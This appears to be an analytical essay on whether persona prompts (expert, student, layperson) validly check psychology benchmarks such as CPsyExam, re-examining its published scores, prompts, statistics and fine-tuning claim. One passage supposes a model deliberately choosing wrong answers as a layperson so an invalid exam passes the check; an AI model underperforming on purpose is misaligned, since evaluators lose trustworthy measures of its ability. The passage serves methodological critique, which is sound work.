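# Student and Layperson Prompts as Validity Checks for Domain Benchmarks of Language Models

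## What the check is and what a difference between groups can show

The persona check is one way to test whether a benchmark is a good measure of what language models know about a field. The benchmark's developers run a single model on the same questions several times, prompting it to answer in a different role each time, such as an expert, a student or a layperson. If the score falls as the role becomes less expert, they take this as a sign that the benchmark measures expertise.

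*CPsyExam* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a psychology benchmark built from Chinese examination questions. One example comes from an exam for people who want to teach in middle schools. Which educational psychologist divided the cognitive goals of teaching into six levels, from knowledge to evaluation? The options are Jerome Bruner, Benjamin Bloom, Robert Gagné and David Ausubel, and the correct answer is Bloom.

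In one run, the researchers told the model that it was a seasoned psychology expert and should analyse each option carefully. In another, they told it that it was a psychology student and should answer from what it had learned. In the third, they told it that it was an ordinary person who had never studied psychology, and that it should use common sense and daily experience and could make a reasonable guess if a question was too technical. A real person who had never studied psychology has probably never heard of Bloom's levels and has about a one in four chance of guessing correctly. But the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, are the same in all three runs, so if it could name Bloom as the expert, the weights still hold the name when it answers as the ordinary person. The model that Zhao and colleagues used scored highest as the expert and lowest as the ordinary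 person, and they counted this in their benchmark's favour.

An exam like theirs is a domain benchmark: a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure a model's knowledge or skill in one field. The instruction that sets the role is a persona prompt. The benchmark here should measure expertise in psychology, which is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that testers have to infer from behaviour. The term comes from psychological testing, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) described a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. It depends on the interpretation, so the same questions can have good validity for showing that a model knows the textbook but poor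 validity for showing that it could help a troubled teenager.

A prompt can also ask a model to answer as a layperson or to answer for one, and the difference can affect accuracy. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 2,410 multiple-choice questions with prompts that gave the model a role ("You are a lawyer") or named its listener ("You are talking to a fireman"). Accuracy was slightly higher with the listener prompts. The persona check uses role prompts. Naming a listener can also lower accuracy. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), every model tested did somewhat worse for users with less education or weaker English. If a layperson prompt doesn't make clear whether the layperson is the speaker or the listener, a lower score may come from the model simplifying for its audience rather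 than playing someone who doesn't know the subject.

### The inference in steps

Written out, the reasoning behind the check looks like this:

1. The layperson prompt lowers the amount of domain knowledge that the model uses.
2. The prompt changes nothing else that affects the score.
3. The score falls.
4. So the score depends on domain knowledge.

Only the fall in the score is observed. The conclusion also depends on the two claims about what the prompt does, both of which are assumptions.

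The claim that the prompt lowers the knowledge in use depends on simulated ignorance, which means the model acts as if it lacked knowledge that it still has. This is fairly hard to do well. On the Bloom question, the model would have to judge whether an ordinary person knows the answer, conclude that most don't, and then choose as such a person would, which means being wrong most of the time. The model's knowledge can still influence its choice, which is called knowledge leakage. Persona fidelity is how closely a model's performance matches its persona's level of knowledge, and *Principled Personas* (2025) lists it among the things a persona prompt should deliver. Fidelity can fail in either direction. A model may keep answering everything correctly as a layperson, or it may miss questions that any layperson would get right.

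The claim that nothing else changes seems weaker, at least for prompts like the ones above. The expert prompt asks for analysis of each option, while the ordinary-person prompt allows guessing. This changes the effort requested, and even an expert scores lower when careless. A model might also infer that the tester expects an ignorant character to be wrong, and choose wrong options for that reason.

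A model that plays a layperson by getting questions wrong on purpose can make an invalid exam pass the persona check. Suppose the correct option on a psychology exam is always the longest one, so anyone who spots the pattern can get full marks without knowing any psychology. Such a model picks the longest option every time when prompted as an expert and scores perfectly, but deliberately picks other options when prompted as a layperson, and its score collapses. The exam passes the check because the two scores differ, even though the difference has nothing to do with knowledge of psychology.

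Two comparisons help test the claim. One is the no-persona baseline, the score when the prompt gives no role, which shows whether the expert role raised the score or the layperson role lowered it. The other is an irrelevant persona, defined by a trait that should not affect the answers, such as a name or a favourite colour. If a favourite colour changes the score about as much as a stated ignorance of psychology, the drop has little to do with psychology. *Principled Personas* treats it as a separate requirement, called robustness, that such traits should not affect performance, and reports that personas change the performance of nine open-weight models in several undesirable ways.

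Even if both assumptions hold, a difference between groups shows only that the score depends at least partly on domain knowledge. The score may also depend on many other things, and the exam may cover only a small part of the field. Fifty questions about Freud would probably separate a faithful expert persona from a faithful lay one, but they would not be an adequate test of psychology as a whole.

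### Known groups

The idea is much older than language models. In a known-groups comparison, testers check whether scores differ between groups already known to differ in the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave, who wrote it, showed that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. Churchgoing is not the same as a favourable attitude, since people attend for many reasons. But if the two groups had scored alike, Cronbach and Meehl write, the result "would have seriously challenged the test".

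They wanted only a rough match between group and score. Some churchgoers are lukewarm and some absentees are devout, so the groups should overlap, and a test that separates them too cleanly is probably measuring group membership rather than devotion. For example, they would distrust an intelligence test item that correlates .95 with age among schoolchildren, because it is close to a measure of age.

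The church study differs from a persona check in two ways. Its churchgoers already attended church before the study, whereas a model belongs to the "layperson" group only because the prompt puts it there. Each group in the church study also had many people in it, so the researchers could see how much scores varied from person to person. A persona check on one model has a group size of one. It can show how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions, but not how much scores vary among laypeople or whether their range overlaps with that of experts.

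Cronbach and Meehl also discuss something closer to a persona prompt. When people are hard to tell apart without the test, an experimenter can try to change one person's state and see whether the test detects the change. Their example is a memory effect that might indicate how personally involved someone feels in a task. The experimenter gives instructions that raise involvement in some tasks and lower it in others, then compares what the person remembers. This is the most favourable precedent for the persona check because it also uses instructions to create a difference within a single test-taker.

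The same pages contain a much less favourable precedent. Cronbach and Meehl list changes in score under different directions, such as "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer", among the findings that put an upper limit on a test's validity. If a passing influence can change a score widely, the score is a poor guide to what the person is typically like. Which precedent applies depends on what the directions do. Instructions that make someone care more about a task change the thing under study, whereas telling a job applicant to look good changes the answers but not the personality. A layperson prompt seems closer to the job applicant's case, because the model still has all the knowledge, although a defender could reply that the construct is the knowledge a model draws on, which the prompt does change.

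Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later named what goes wrong in the applicant's case. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two threats to construct validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out parts of the construct, as the fifty questions on Freud would. It can also be too broad, so that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This variance can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam in difficult English penalises poor readers who know their history, or too easy, as when the layout of the questions gives the answers away. Messick counts habits of responding and readiness to guess among its sources, and a persona prompt may well change both. Whether the model follows the role at all is another source.

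He did think that studies of expected differences between groups, and of the effects of experimental treatments, were probably more illuminating than the usual tables of correlations. For novices and experts, he proposed comparing how they solve problems, which reveals more than comparing their total scores. His example of a treatment for a knowledge test was teaching people the subject, which should raise their scores. A persona prompt is also a treatment, but unlike teaching, it doesn't change what the model knows.

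### What an expected difference is worth

Medical educators have relied heavily on such comparisons, and the sharpest criticism of them also comes from medical educators. David Cook, a physician and education researcher at the Mayo Clinic, argued in the mid-2010s that comparing experts with novices adds little to the case for a test. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, restate the argument with an extreme example, in which a test of suturing actually measures sterile technique and ignores the stitches. Senior physicians will very likely outscore third-year medical students on this test because they are better at sterile technique as well. An investigator who sees the gap may then wrongly conclude that the test measures suturing.

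Comparisons between experts and novices are confounded because the groups also differ in age, confidence, familiarity with exams and even hair colour. The difference an investigator means to measure is therefore only one possible explanation for a gap between them. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, which validates a simulation for medical students largely by comparing experts with novices, acknowledges this problem and cites Cook's phrase for it, the "grey hair index". Counting grey hairs could also distinguish expert surgeons from novices, even though it doesn't measure surgical skill.

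If senior surgeons do no better than students on a supposed test of suturing, something is badly wrong with the test, and the result is hard to explain away. Cook and Hatala quote Cook's conclusion that such comparisons are most interesting when they "fail to discriminate groups that should be different" or find differences where there should be none. A good test should show an expected difference, but so do many bad tests. Researchers have relied on such differences anyway. In a review of 417 studies of simulation-based assessments that Cook and Hatala report, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those offered no other evidence of validity.

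The persona check has a real advantage over a comparison of people, because the expert and the layperson are the same model with the same weights and don't differ in schooling or age. But the prompt can still confound the comparison by changing the model's effort, its willingness to guess and its interpretation of what the user wants. These explanations predict the same result that the benchmark's builders hope to see. With three roles, a random ordering would come out as expert, student, layperson one time in six, so the full order is stronger evidence against chance than a single gap. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a model that simply performs worse in less expert roles would produce the same order on any exam.

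Cook thought a known-groups comparison was worth having for the warning it gives when groups do not differ, but that warning is also much weaker with personas. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* says that if a test does not separate human experts from novices, either the experts are not really experts or the test is a poor one. Credentials and track records can help settle which is true for people, but the first explanation is always possible with personas, because a persona may not change how a model answers. Most of the 162 personas that Zheng and colleagues tried had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, and two of their models, Qwen2.5 at 7 and at 72 billion parameters, were insensitive to all 162. Their prompts were only a line long and named jobs and relationships, so a detailed description of an ignorant person might have more effect.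 Still, finding no difference between personas on such a model would be evidence about the model and tell us almost nothing about the exam. Scores can also be the same because the questions are so easy that every role gets them right, or so hard that none does.

Some invented numbers make the position clearer. They are illustrative only, and no study has estimated them. Say that before running the check, a researcher gives even odds, a probability of 0.5, that a benchmark measures expertise. If it does, the chance of a drop under the layperson role is 0.8; it falls short of certainty because the model may ignore the role. If the benchmark does not measure expertise, the chance of a drop is still 0.6, because a model may answer worse in a humble role whatever the questions are about. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the benchmark measures expertise once the drop has appeared:

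(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

If no drop appears, the sum uses the chances of that outcome, 0.2 and 0.4:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33

So a successful check raises the researcher's estimate of the probability that the benchmark is valid only slightly, from 50% to 57%. A failed check changes the estimate more, lowering it to 33%, but that is still a substantial chance that the benchmark is valid.

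In a study of real surgeons and students, by comparison, a good test of suturing almost always separates the two groups, and a bad test often does too. To use made-up figures again, the probabilities might be 0.98 for the good test and 0.8 for the bad one.

| Illustrative case | Chance of a difference if the test is good | Chance of a difference if it is bad | Belief after a difference | Belief after none |
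|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona check on a model | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Real experts and novices | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

A difference between groups supports the test about equally whether the groups are real people or personas given to a model. Finding no difference is almost enough to reject the test when the groups are real people, but it is much weaker evidence with personas, because the model may not have answered as the persona it was given.

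The best way to improve the check is to lower the chance of a drop on a bad benchmark, which is now 0.6. If a better design reduced it to 0.2, the same drop would raise the researcher's belief that the benchmark is good from 0.5 to 0.8. That design would have to rule out the other reasons for a drop, which running the same three prompts again does not do.

### Tests for people, taken by models

Since 2025, several researchers have applied this theory directly to model benchmarks. For the broadest survey, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from the main conferences in machine learning and language processing. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A builder who runs a persona check is at least trying to provide evidence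 of validity. The reviewers advise measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", which reflects Messick's concern. They recommend testing separately whether a model can follow instructions and formats, so that failures there are not mistaken for failures of knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) goes further and proposes applying the formal models of measurement theory to benchmark results, because reliable benchmarks are only a means to reliable estimates of capability.

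A more basic objection is that theory built for people may not carry over to models. A licensing exam substitutes for observing doctors at work by asking questions whose answers, in people, tend to go along with being ready to practise. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, see no compelling reason to assume that the exams do the same job for models. They keep the theory but want new evidence, with each benchmark compared with performance on real clinical records. Fauss (2025), in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?*, written for the Educational Testing Service, is more doubtful that the theory applies. One way to validate a college admissions test is to see how high scorers do at college, and this can't be done for models because they don't attend college.

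Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to stop using human tests on AI systems and to develop tests made for them. They compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the arm has no pulse. They argue that because the tests were calibrated on people, the links between items and trait may not hold for language models. The trait itself is also an abstraction from human lives and may not correspond to anything in a model. They also criticize studies that would be unlikely to produce a clearly negative result even if the claim were false, and this criticism applies fairly well to the 0.6 in the example above.

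The condition they want tested is measurement invariance. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the answers, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the hidden trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. Among test-takers with the same level y of the trait, in other words, it should make no difference to the answers which group they belong to. If it does make a difference, comparing the groups' scores as though they measured the same thing is unsafe.

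How much this objection weakens a domain benchmark depends on what its builders claim. Personality is a hard case because it is unclear what would count as a model having one. It is easier to say what would count as a model knowing who devised the six levels, and a researcher who claims only that a model can answer such questions needs no theory of a hidden trait. The objection matters when the researcher claims that the model is competent in psychology, because the inference from exam answers to competence rests on evidence about people.

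The persona check has a small advantage here because its evidence comes from a model. Even a well-run comparison of real psychologists with real laypeople shows only that the exam works in people, and the objection is that this may not transfer to models.

But the check runs into a problem when we apply the invariance condition to it, with the three roles as the groups. On the obvious reading, ξ is what the model knows, which is the same in all three roles. Any drop in the score then means that the answers depend on the role at a fixed level of knowledge, so invariance fails, and the drop that was supposed to support the exam's validity counts against it. A defender can avoid this by defining ξ as the knowledge the model uses while in the role. That construct is coherent, but the check measures it only through the score, which is what needs validating.

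## A Chinese psychology exam answered as expert, student and ordinary person

Zhao and colleagues presented CPsyExam at the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025. They built it from more than 22,000 questions on 39 subjects, drawn from four Chinese examination systems. Students sit the graduate entrance exams to get into master's and doctoral programmes in psychology, and future counsellors and schoolteachers sit the exams for their own professions. Adults who study on their own take the self-study exams, which cover psychology as used in other fields, including advertising, tourism and agricultural extension. Zhao and colleagues scraped practice websites and scanned books for the questions, removed duplicates, and shuffled the answer options so that a model would gain less from having seen a question in training.

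The exam has a knowledge part, which includes the Bloom question, and a case part. In a typical case, a 28-year-old man can't stop thinking about pointless matters, such as how much water to use when washing fruit. The test-taker has to choose his core psychological problem from low mood, inner conflict, pessimism and hostility, and the answer is inner conflict. Someone with no training might get this right by reading carefully, but is much less likely to get the Bloom question right that way.

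Both parts also contain single-answer and multiple-answer questions. One multiple-answer question asks what personality includes according to Jung, and a model gets the mark only if it picks consciousness, the personal unconscious and the collective unconscious, but not the preconscious. With four options, there are eleven ways to choose two or more, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time, compared with 25% on a single-answer question.

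The persona check used the test set's 3,902 multiple-choice questions but not its 200 written-answer questions.

### The three scores

Zhao and colleagues ran the check on one model, ChatGLM2-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model trained on Chinese and English text. It scored 43.46% when prompted to answer as an expert, 38.93% as a student and 38.03% as an ordinary person.

They wrote that the student and the ordinary person did "significantly" worse than the expert, but they reported no statistical test. They concluded that the exam has "a strong ability to differentiate between levels of psychological knowledge". As evidence, they reported that the model did 11.64% better as an expert than as a student, and 14.29% better than as an ordinary person.

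Those percentages are relative gains. The expert's lead over the student is 43.46 − 38.93 = 4.53 percentage points, which is 11.64% of the student's score. The lead over the ordinary person is 5.43 points. Of the 3,902 questions, the expert got about 177 more right than the student and 212 more than the ordinary person. A reader who takes "14.29%" to mean percentage points will think the gap between the expert and the ordinary person is more than twice its actual size.

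The ordinary person's score of 38% is also high for somebody who has never studied psychology. Random guessing would give about 21% on this mix of questions, or slightly less if some have five options. The model's lead over guessing as an ordinary person was about three quarters of its lead as an expert. Real laypeople would also beat guessing, since common sense helps with some of the cases, but Zhao and colleagues report no scores from real laypeople, so nobody knows whether 38% is realistic.

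### The three prompts

Zhao and colleagues print all three prompts in full, in Chinese and in English translation. The roles differ in much more than their supposed knowledge of psychology.

| Part of the prompt | Expert | Student | Ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | "Should" have broad theoretical knowledge, clinical experience and quick, accurate judgement | "Might" understand some basic theories and be learning the methods | "Might" have life experience, common sense and an interest in psychology |
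| Which answer to choose | The correct one, using professional expertise | The most reasonable one, using what the student has learned | The most reasonable one, using daily experience |
| What to do when unsure | Assume the most plausible scenario and rely on professional experience | Infer from the information in the question | Make a reasonable guess |
| Effort | Follow the rules strictly and analyse each option carefully | Try to answer from what has been learned | Try to answer from everyday life |
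| Stated purpose | The most accurate and objective answer | A deeper understanding of psychology | A first understanding of psychology and its practical uses |
| Analysis in the reply | None, answer only (in the Chinese text) | No instruction | No instruction |

The expert has to be correct, while the student and the ordinary person only have to find an answer they think is reasonable. A model that took this difference literally might score lower as the student or the ordinary person, even on questions it could answer confidently.

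The difference in the last row is easy to miss because the English translation omits it. The Chinese expert prompt tells the model to analyse each option carefully, then ends by telling it to give only the answer, without any analysis. The other two prompts lack this last instruction and instead express the hope that the reply will promote an understanding of psychology, which a model could easily take as a request for an explanation.

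This could have raised or lowered the scores. Writing out reasoning before answering might have helped the student and the ordinary person. It might also have produced long replies that the scoring program could not extract an answer from, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many replies the program failed to parse.

Other results in the paper also suggest that the form of the reply matters a lot. Qwen models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters all scored 24.99% on the single-answer knowledge questions when given no worked examples, which is 580 of 2,321 questions each. Models of such different sizes would be unlikely to score the same if the scores reflected knowledge of psychology. Probably either all three gave the same letter every time, or the scoring program defaulted to one letter when it could not read the reply.

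The scores also fit the wording of the prompts rather well. The student and ordinary-person prompts share most of their phrasing, and their scores are 0.9 points apart. The expert prompt differs from both in every row of the table, and its score is 4.5 points above the higher of the two. If the stated level of knowledge were driving the scores, there should be a large gap between a psychology student and someone who has never studied it, since students are the people who sit many of these exams. This evidence is only suggestive, because a small model may be bad at telling a student from a layperson but still respond to the word "expert".

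No model was tested without a role, so these scores have no baseline for comparison. The whole benchmark uses the expert prompt as its standard prompt, so even the regular scores of GPT-4 and the other models come from an expert role.

### Which score belongs to the expert

The expert prompt's score of 43.46% already appears as the main result for ChatGLM2-6B in the version of the paper that Zhao and colleagues posted in May 2024, which has no persona check. They seem to have written the student and ordinary-person prompts later and compared the new scores with the old one.

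The origin of the old score matters because the researchers tested every model in two settings. The zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and the five-shot prompt contains five, which they took from a separate set of questions. In a note to their main table, they explain that each model's average uses the better of the two settings, without identifying which.

The averages in the bottom row below do not appear in the paper. They are calculated from its published scores and question counts, with each of the four question types weighted by its number of questions.

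| Type of question | Questions | ChatGLM2-6B, zero-shot | ChatGLM2-6B, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, single-answer | 2,321 | 49.89% | 53.81% |
| Knowledge, multiple-answer | 781 | 9.86% | 14.85% |
| Case, single-answer | 600 | 52.50% | 48.50% |
| Case, multiple-answer | 200 | 16.00% | 20.00% |
| All (calculated) | 3,902 | 40.54% | 43.46% |

The five-shot average matches the published expert score to two decimal places. The same weighting also reproduces all four averages in an older description of the project by Zhao and colleagues, which confirms the method. Those averages are 39.81% zero-shot and 44.00% five-shot for the knowledge part, and 43.38% zero-shot and 41.38% five-shot for the case part.

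The expert prompt included five worked examples, but Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the student and ordinary-person prompts did too. If they did, the comparison is fair in this respect and the gaps of 4.5 and 5.4 points stand. If the two new roles ran zero-shot, the right score to compare them with is 40.54%, and the gaps shrink to 1.6 and 2.5 points. The rest of the published difference would then come from the worked examples rather than the role.

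A third possibility, and the most favorable to the authors, is that they used the better of two settings for every role, as in their main table. The student's zero-shot score would then be at most 38.93%, so the zero-shot gap would be at least 1.6 points and the five-shot gap at least 4.5.

If the prompts were five-shot, the model would be given five psychology questions with correct answers just before playing a person who has never studied psychology. Those examples would indicate that the task is to answer correctly, which conflicts with the role.

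The zero-shot reading has a different problem, because the entire drop could have happened on the multiple-answer questions, with no change on questions like the one about Bloom. The model got 109 multiple-answer questions right as a zero-shot expert (77 on knowledge and 32 on cases). It got 63 fewer questions right overall as a zero-shot student and 98 fewer as a zero-shot ordinary person. Zhao and colleagues give a single overall score for each role, so there is no way to check which questions account for the drop.

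### Sampling error and paired comparison

The student prompt scored 0.9 points higher than the ordinary-person prompt, a difference of 35 questions. The claim that the scores fall in the expected order depends on this small gap being real.

If the researchers had drawn a different 3,902 questions from the same exams, the student and ordinary-person scores would both have changed a little by chance. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score *p* on *n* questions, which is about 0.78 points for each role. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores would be √(0.78² + 0.78²), or about 1.10 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −1.3 to +3.1 points. It includes zero, so on this calculation the ordinary person might do as well as the student, or better,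 on another set of questions.

The next table applies the same calculation to every pair of roles. These intervals are also new calculations from the published scores.

| Comparison | Gap if all roles were five-shot | Gap if only the expert's published score was five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert minus student | 4.5 points (2.4 to 6.7) | 1.6 points (−0.6 to 3.8) |
| Expert minus ordinary person | 5.4 points (3.3 to 7.6) | 2.5 points (0.3 to 4.7) |
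| Student minus ordinary person | 0.9 points (−1.3 to 3.1) | 0.9 points (−1.3 to 3.1) |

The right-hand column compares the student and the ordinary person with the expert's zero-shot score. In this comparison, the expert's lead over the student could also be due to chance, and only the interval for the gap between the expert and the ordinary person excludes zero, by a small margin.

But the runs were not independent, because the same model answered the same questions in every role, and a question that is easy for the student is probably easy for the ordinary person too. When two scores rise and fall together, the difference between them is steadier than either score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra questions.

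A standard way to do this with right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare two sets of answers to the same items. Let *b* be the number of questions that the student got right and the ordinary person got wrong, and *c* the number for which the reverse is true. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

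The test excludes questions that both roles got right or both got wrong, because they carry no information about a difference between the roles. The result is significant at the 5% level if χ² is above 3.84.

The published scores give *b* − *c* = 35, so the numerator is 34² = 1,156. The number of questions on which the two roles had different results, *b* + *c*, can't be calculated from those scores. The statistic exceeds 3.84 only if *b* + *c* is 300 or less, which is under 8% of the exam.

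Two invented cases show how much depends on this. If the student got 167 questions right that the ordinary person missed, and the reverse happened on 132, then χ² is 3.87 and the gap is just significant. If the numbers were 518 and 483, χ² would be 1.15 and the gap could easily be chance. Both cases produce the scores that Zhao and colleagues published. Telling them apart would require the model's answers to each question in each role, which are unpublished. ChatGLM2-6B was guessing on much of this exam, so a change of wording could well have flipped more than 300 results, too many for the gap to be significant, but this is speculation.

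The same test gives stronger support for the expert's lead. If all the roles were five-shot, the expert led the student by 177 questions, which would be significant however many results changed. If the student was zero-shot, the expert led by 63 questions, which would be significant only if about 1,000 or fewer results changed.

Three roles also require three comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends paired comparison to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions. He finds that claims about how models rank hold up only after accounting for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. The simplest correction here is to divide the 5% error rate by three. The student's lead over the ordinary person would then be significant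 only if about 200 or fewer results had changed. Mandujano Reyes also allows for questions that come in related groups, such as CPsyExam's 39 subjects.

All of this concerns chance in the choice of questions. The wording of the prompts adds uncertainty that more questions would not reduce. Each role had only one wording, and a slightly different description of a student might move the score by more than 0.9 points.

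### Fine-tuning on the exam's own questions

Zhao and colleagues have a second argument for their exam's validity. They fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B on questions from the exam's training set, and its score on the test set rose from 43.46% to 46.08%, higher than that of every other open model they tested. They concluded that the knowledge in the questions is "highly consistent and relevant to psychology".

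This resembles Messick's example of teaching people the subject, but the training questions came from the same websites and books as the test questions. The gain therefore shows that the two sets of questions are similar. A model trained on half of an astrology exam would probably do better on the other half too, even though the exam doesn't test psychology. If the researchers had instead taught the model psychology from textbooks, a higher score would be good evidence that their exam tests psychology.

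The ranking adds little, because ChatGLM2-6B was already the best of the open models before the fine-tuning.

The published rise of 2.62 points also comes from comparing different settings. Using the same weighting as before, 46.08% is the fine-tuned model's average with no worked examples (zero-shot), while 43.46% is the original model's average with five (five-shot). When both models are tested in the same setting, the gain is larger than 2.62 points zero-shot and smaller five-shot. The totals in the bottom row are again new calculations.

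| Type of question | Training questions | Zero-shot change | Five-shot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, single-answer | 6,852 | +3.97 points | +1.64 points |
| Knowledge, multiple-answer | 2,230 | +12.04 points | +5.12 points |
| Case, single-answer | 44 | −0.33 points | +1.17 points |
| Case, multiple-answer | 729 | +16.00 points | −4.50 points |
| All (calculated) | 9,855 | +5.54 points | +1.95 points |

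In the zero-shot setting, the largest gains are on the multiple-answer questions, which make up a quarter of the test but account for 126 of the 216 extra correct answers. One explanation is that the model learned the format. Before fine-tuning, it got 9.86% of the multiple-answer knowledge questions right, about what random guessing would give. A model gets no credit on these questions when it picks only one option, and it can learn to pick several without learning any psychology.

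Results from stronger models make this explanation more plausible. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, five worked examples raised GPT-4's score on multiple-answer knowledge questions from 10.76% to 43.79%, but its score on single-answer ones by only 2 points. *Psyche-R1* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-4o, on the same exam. Five examples raised its multiple-answer scores by about 24 points in both parts of the exam, and its single-answer scores by 1 to 2 points. Five examples can't have taught GPT-4o that much psychology, so they must mostly have shown it how to answer.

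The case questions support the same conclusion. The training set has 729 multiple-answer case questions but only 44 single-answer ones. After training, the zero-shot score rose by 16 points on the multiple-answer cases and did not rise on the single-answer cases. If the model had become better at understanding patients, both scores should have risen. With five worked examples in the prompt, training lowered the multiple-answer score instead. The test has only 200 questions of this type, so some of the difference between the zero-shot and five-example results may be due to chance.

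The gain of almost 4 points on single-answer knowledge questions is harder to dismiss. The model already scored about 50% on these, so it could clearly answer questions of this type, and the 95% interval for the gain is about 1 to 7 points if the runs are treated as independent. Some of the gain probably comes from knowledge. This could be general knowledge of psychology, or facts that practice exams often repeat in slightly different words, which a search for exact duplicates would miss.

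The result may also depend on the choice of model. In the May 2024 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a different model, ChatGLM3-6B, and its five-shot average rose from 42.23% to 43.70%. Its zero-shot average did not improve, at 41.06% before training and 41.03% after. That version also listed the multiple-choice format as a limitation, because a model's ability to handle such questions might distort its score. The COLING version no longer mentions this limitation, although its results give good reason to include it.

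### Later scores, and whether anyone has repeated the check

The project's public pages do not show which setting the student and ordinary-person prompts used. Zhao and colleagues' instructions for running the exam include an option for the number of worked examples but none for the role. *CPsyExam Dataset* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which describes the public data, lists each question with its options and an explanation of the correct answer, but no model replies.

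No one seems to have published a repetition of the check, on CPsyExam or on another benchmark. Dai and colleagues used the exam to compare models and did not vary the role. Repeating the check would not be difficult, since the prompts are in print and the questions can be downloaded.

It would also be a better test now, because ChatGLM2-6B had little knowledge to suppress. It got half of the single-answer knowledge questions right without worked examples. If it guessed at random on the rest, it could answer only about a third of them without guessing, and a persona prompt can only suppress the answers in that third. Dai and colleagues report 87.49% on the same questions for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which by the same reasoning could answer about five sixths of them without guessing. Its overall zero-shot score was 78.28%. If DeepSeek-R1 imitated an ignorant person convincingly, its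 score would have to fall by tens of points, which would be easy to distinguish from the effect of a few worked examples.

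## How expertise personas change test accuracy

Psychology professors know more psychology than laypeople, but a model told to answer as a professor may not score higher than one told to answer as a layperson, so researchers have to test whether it does. A persona can stand in for a group of people only if the model's score follows the expertise stated in the prompt, and keeps doing so when the subject, wording or model changes.

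### Experts, students and ordinary people on MMLU

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They gave MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Each prompt showed a question with its four options and used one of six phrasings to ask which answer the model would choose if it were a certain persona. The researchers scored the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a rambling reply could not lower its score.

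The personas were of four kinds. For a question on high school computer science, the task expert was a "high school computer science expert". The related experts were experts in the exam's other scientific and technical subjects, and the unrelated experts were experts in the humanities, the social sciences and the remaining subjects. The neutral roles were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person".

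Task experts scored highest in each of the exam's four broad fields, followed by related experts and then unrelated experts. This supports the persona check, because all three personas are called experts and differ only in their field.

In three of the four subjects that Salewski and colleagues plot in detail, every kind of expert, including the unrelated experts, scored higher than the neutral roles. But an expert in philosophy has no obvious advantage over a student when the question is about human ageing. If the philosopher still scores higher, the word "expert" seems to have an effect separate from domain knowledge. Perhaps it makes the model imitate text in which answers tend to be right, whatever the subject. Comparing a psychology expert with an ordinary person can't separate the two effects, because the personas differ both in their field and in being called an expert.

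The four subjects were hand-picked as illustrations, so finding the pattern in three of them is little evidence of how common it is. In the fourth, high school macroeconomics, Vicuna with the task expert persona did little better than guessing, and the expected order did not hold. The order also failed in other subjects that Vicuna could barely do.

The supplement also reports a different pattern for ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model). Its neutral roles did about as well as the related experts and better than the unrelated ones. So being called an expert in the wrong subject seems to have helped Vicuna and hurt ChatGPT on the same questions. A benchmark builder would therefore get a different estimate of how far an ordinary person falls behind, depending on which of the two models they chose.

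The design used by Salewski and colleagues limits what we can learn about the validity check. They averaged the results for the "student" and "person" personas, so we can't tell whether the student did better. They also included no run without a persona.

The task expert's lead may also come partly from the subject name in its prompt. "High school computer science expert" names the subject, while "student" doesn't. The researchers found that scores rose when they switched to MMLU's official prompt, which also names the subject, and they suggest that the name gives the model a clue.

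### Three measures of a persona's effect

*Principled Personas* supplies the missing baseline. It tests nine open-weight models from three families (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in all. Fourteen of the tasks come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and one of these has 798 psychology questions.

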